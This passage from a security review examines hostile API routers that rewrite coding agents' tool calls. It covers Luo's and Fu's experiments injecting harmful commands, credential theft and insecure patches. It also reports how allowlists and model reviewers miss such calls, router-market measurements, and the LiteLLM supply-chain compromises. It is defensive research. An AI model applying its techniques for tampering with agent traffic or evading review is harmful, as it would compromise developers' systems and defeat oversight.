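A router can change a model's answer after the model has produced it, so training the model to ignore injected instructions gives no protection against this attack. Luo and colleagues tested five models on the Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with ten agent roles. Rewriting one field of the answer redirected the agent in 89.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 42.6 per cent for instructions injected into the prompt and 28.1 per cent for instructions injected into tool results. They caution that these rates are not directly comparable,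 because only the injections had to get past the model's training.

Defences around the model can fail for the same reason. CaMeL trusts the plan its model writes, but that plan also arrives through the router. With Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered the router's attack success rate from 74.6 to 50.1 per cent, and task completion fell from 87.2 to 37.9 per cent.

Luo and colleagues also showed that a router can harm a software release without falsifying any test result. Their router added a security weakness to patches for Django, a widely used web framework. They used the 12 of 18 bug reports where they could reliably force such an edit. A hidden security test failed in 69.0 per cent of attacked runs and 10.5 per cent of honest runs. The public tests, which check only whether the software works, passed in 51.7 per cent of attacked runs and 58.1 per cent of honest runs. More attacked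 runs failed the security test than passed the public tests, so some insecure patches must have failed both, and the attack did not always go unnoticed.

The effect was clearer on APPS, a set of programming problems. The weakness appeared in 99.7 per cent of the solutions that passed the public tests. A release agent that required an authenticated pass from an honest build server would still have released these solutions, because the pass was genuine.

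### The SIDEL experiment

Fu and colleagues wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, adding faulty code, stealing private data and tampering with software dependencies. Of these, 277 ran a shell command, 74 created a file and 49 edited one. For each configuration, they tried every call on three bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, for a total of 1,200 runs.

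The SIDEL test framework records an ordinary run and then replays the provider's responses, changing one of them at a randomly chosen turn. The agent carries out the calls on a real copy of the software project inside an isolated container. The replay removes the model's usual variation between runs, so a difference in behaviour can be traced to the injected call.

Fu and colleagues tested four levels of intervention. The table translates them into the operations used in the formal attack models.

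| Level | What the router delivers | Change to the sequence of tool calls | Change to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the harmful call | Replacement of the original calls | Deletion |
| 2 | The original response and the harmful call | Insertion | None |
| 3 | The original response with the harmful call added and the text revised | Insertion | Replacement |
| 4 | A newly generated response that includes the harmful call | Replacement of the whole response | Replacement |

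A supervisor that sees only events cannot tell level 2 from level 3 when both add the same call in the same place. The wording matters only to a person or model that reads it.

### Why the agents refused nothing

The main measure was the defence success rate, the share of harmful calls that the agent refused before execution. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode all scored 0 per cent at every level. They refused none of the 19,200 harmful calls, which came from 1,200 runs for each of the 16 combinations.

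This result is largely due to the settings. Fu and colleagues ran each agent in a mode that approves tool calls automatically, so no step between the router and the shell could refuse a call. The experiment still confirms that none of the four agents has a built-in check on where a call came from. Crosley reports a similar finding by Liu and colleagues, who sent rewritten calls to Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of these agents checked whether the response had been changed, but Liu and colleagues measured only whether the calls arrived in a valid format, not whether the agents executed them.

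Fu and colleagues then tried more restrictive modes:

| Agent | Modes tested | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | plan, acceptEdits, auto, bypassPermissions | 0% in each |
| Codex | Auto, Full Access | 0% in each |
| Cursor | Auto-review, Run Everything | 0% in each |
| OpenCode | Plan, Build with all permissions allowed | 0% in each |

Claude Code's plan mode is meant to keep the agent from changing anything, but it relies on an instruction to the model, which has no effect on a router that adds a call after the model has answered. Some other modes ask a model to review a call before it runs. Those review requests also went through the router, so an adversary controlling the router could tamper with the verdict.

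Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. The zeros therefore do not show whether an attentive person would have stopped the calls.

Changing the model made no difference to the defence success rate either. With Claude Code at level 1, the rate was 0 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. The agents still did most of their ordinary work. Task completion fell by 0.91 percentage points with each DeepSeek model and by about 7.3 points with the other two, and the average run took 0.30 to 2.13 more turns. A developer who judged the agent by its finished work would have little reason to suspect the router.

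### Allowlists and model-based review

Fu and colleagues added two defences to Claude Code. The first, an allowlist, extracts the web domains and package names from a call and refuses it if any is not on an approved list. The second, a separate language model, reads a summary of the task and the recent calls, then judges the pending one. This reviewer connected directly to its provider, unlike the agents' own review modes. The table gives the defence success rate at each level.

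| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

An allowlist of this kind can judge only calls that name a domain or a package, so it cannot catch a call that adds a logic error to a local file. Liu and colleagues' test of a similar policy shows how much the results depend on the choice of samples. Crosley reports that the policy blocked all 1,000 synthetic attacks and wrongly blocked 1.0 per cent of harmless commands. Those attacks changed download addresses or package names, which the policy checks. In a further test, attackers who knew about the policy got past it every time.

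The reviewers never inspected calls that edited a file, so the 49 samples of that type got through. Even a perfect reviewer could therefore have stopped only about 88 per cent of the samples.

Both defences also interfered with ordinary work. Of the calls the allowlist refused, between 30 and 44 per cent were harmless. For the reviewers, this share ranged from 9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at level 1 to 53 per cent with Kimi-2.7 Code at level 3. These figures leave out the harmless calls that the defences allowed, so they are not false-alarm rates.

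The differences between levels call for some caution. The allowlist ignores the explanation, so revising the text should not affect it, yet its success rate was 13 points lower at level 3 than at level 2. Either the revision also changed some of the calls, or the results vary for reasons unrelated to how well the attack was disguised. Fu and colleagues used only three underlying tasks and ran each combination of task and harmful call once.

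More than two-thirds of the harmful calls were shell commands. In a harness with a fixed list of permitted actions, a single label such as "run a command" would cover both running a test and stealing a password file. The harness would need to replace general shell access with narrower tools or check the arguments of every command.

### How many routers altered commands

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they opened an account with each router and ran a sandboxed coding agent through it, using their own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. They executed every tool call the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent classified the suspicious cases.

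The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a call into a command or software dependency that an attacker controlled. To detect theft, they sent Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and the key to a small Ethereum account through the routers, then checked whether anyone used them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
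| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues cite this study as finding 9 routers that injected tool calls and 18 that abused credentials. The first figure matches the study. The second seems to be the sum of the 17 routers that used an AWS credential and the one that emptied the Ethereum account, which would be counted twice if it also used an AWS credential.

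The nine routers are 2.1 per cent of the sample. The rate was 3.6 per cent among paid routers (one of 28) and 2.0 per cent among free ones, but a single case is too few to show that paid routers are worse. If the 28 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the paid rate would run from about 0.6 to 18 per cent.

The 428 routers were not a random sample. Crosley notes that most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones, and that the study left out enterprise services. The count may also be too low for this sample. Two of the nine routers injected code only under certain conditions, and a limited test can miss a router whose conditions never arise. The strict definition also excludes a router that quietly deleted a call or changed a harmless-looking value.

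Fu and colleagues assumed a hostile router and tested what it could make an agent do, while Liu and colleagues measured how often hostile routers appeared in one part of the market. Multiplying the two rates would not give a developer's risk, because developers do not pick routers at random, some routers carry far more traffic than others, and a hostile router may leave most sessions alone.

Liu and colleagues also showed that an honest operator's router can come under someone else's control or carry traffic it was not meant to carry. They set up poorly secured decoy routers, which other people then used for real traffic. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of these sessions (91 per cent), the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval. This supports Fu and colleagues' focus on automatic approval, at least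 for people whose traffic reaches insecure routers. The experiment measured how many sessions an attacker could have altered, but the researchers did not alter any.

### Stolen credentials and altered commands

A router can copy a password without changing any messages. In the earlier notation, its observation attack is A_id, the map for no attack, and every supervisor would behave correctly. A signature from the model provider would expose an altered command but would not stop this theft, because the router can read the password in the request before the provider replies. An attested router of the kind that Xie and colleagues propose addresses both tampering and theft by hiding the traffic from the router's operator.

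Stolen credentials can still lead to forged commands later. If a router copies the credential for a deployment service, the router's operator can send a deploy command at any time without going through the agent or its harness. Giving such credentials only to a trusted broker, as described earlier, prevents this as long as the credentials never appear in anything the model reads.

LiteLLM is an open-source router that organisations can run themselves. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) report that an attacker published version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. The packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that it used when building its software. Help Net Security's *Command integrity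 breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package by mistake, but LiteLLM's account is the better source for what happened inside its build process.

*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, describes a release that stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run software together. The theft does not show that the release also rewrote tool calls, although malicious code inside a router could have done so.

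*LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes LiteLLM's statement that its official Docker image, which packages the router with its dependencies, was unaffected because it specified exact versions. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

The Docker image offered no such protection in a later attack. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 an attacker used LiteLLM's release process to publish a compromised version, 1.107.0, through PyPI and Docker. The malicious version stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. Such tools could let an attacker issue commands without altering a model's response.

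Running a router in-house therefore removes the untrusted operator, but the developer still depends on the router's software. Crosley also describes a flaw in LiteLLM, fixed in August 2026, that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The flaw's disclosure does not show that anyone exploited it.

### Malicious tools

A hostile tool server can observe less than a router because it sees only the calls sent to it. Most of the evidence about available tools concerns skills. Truong-Le and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the security company Koi that counted 341 malicious skills for OpenClaw. Like VirusTotal's findings on skills, this count covers harmful packages and does not show how often attacks succeed. It also does not measure how often tool servers return false results, since a skill can do its damage on the user's own machine.

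*MalTool* (2026) examines how easily an attacker could produce more such tools by prompting a coding model. It lists three conditions for a successful attack: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and its code contains the harmful behaviour. The count of malicious skills is evidence only about the third. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need records of installations and agents' tool calls.
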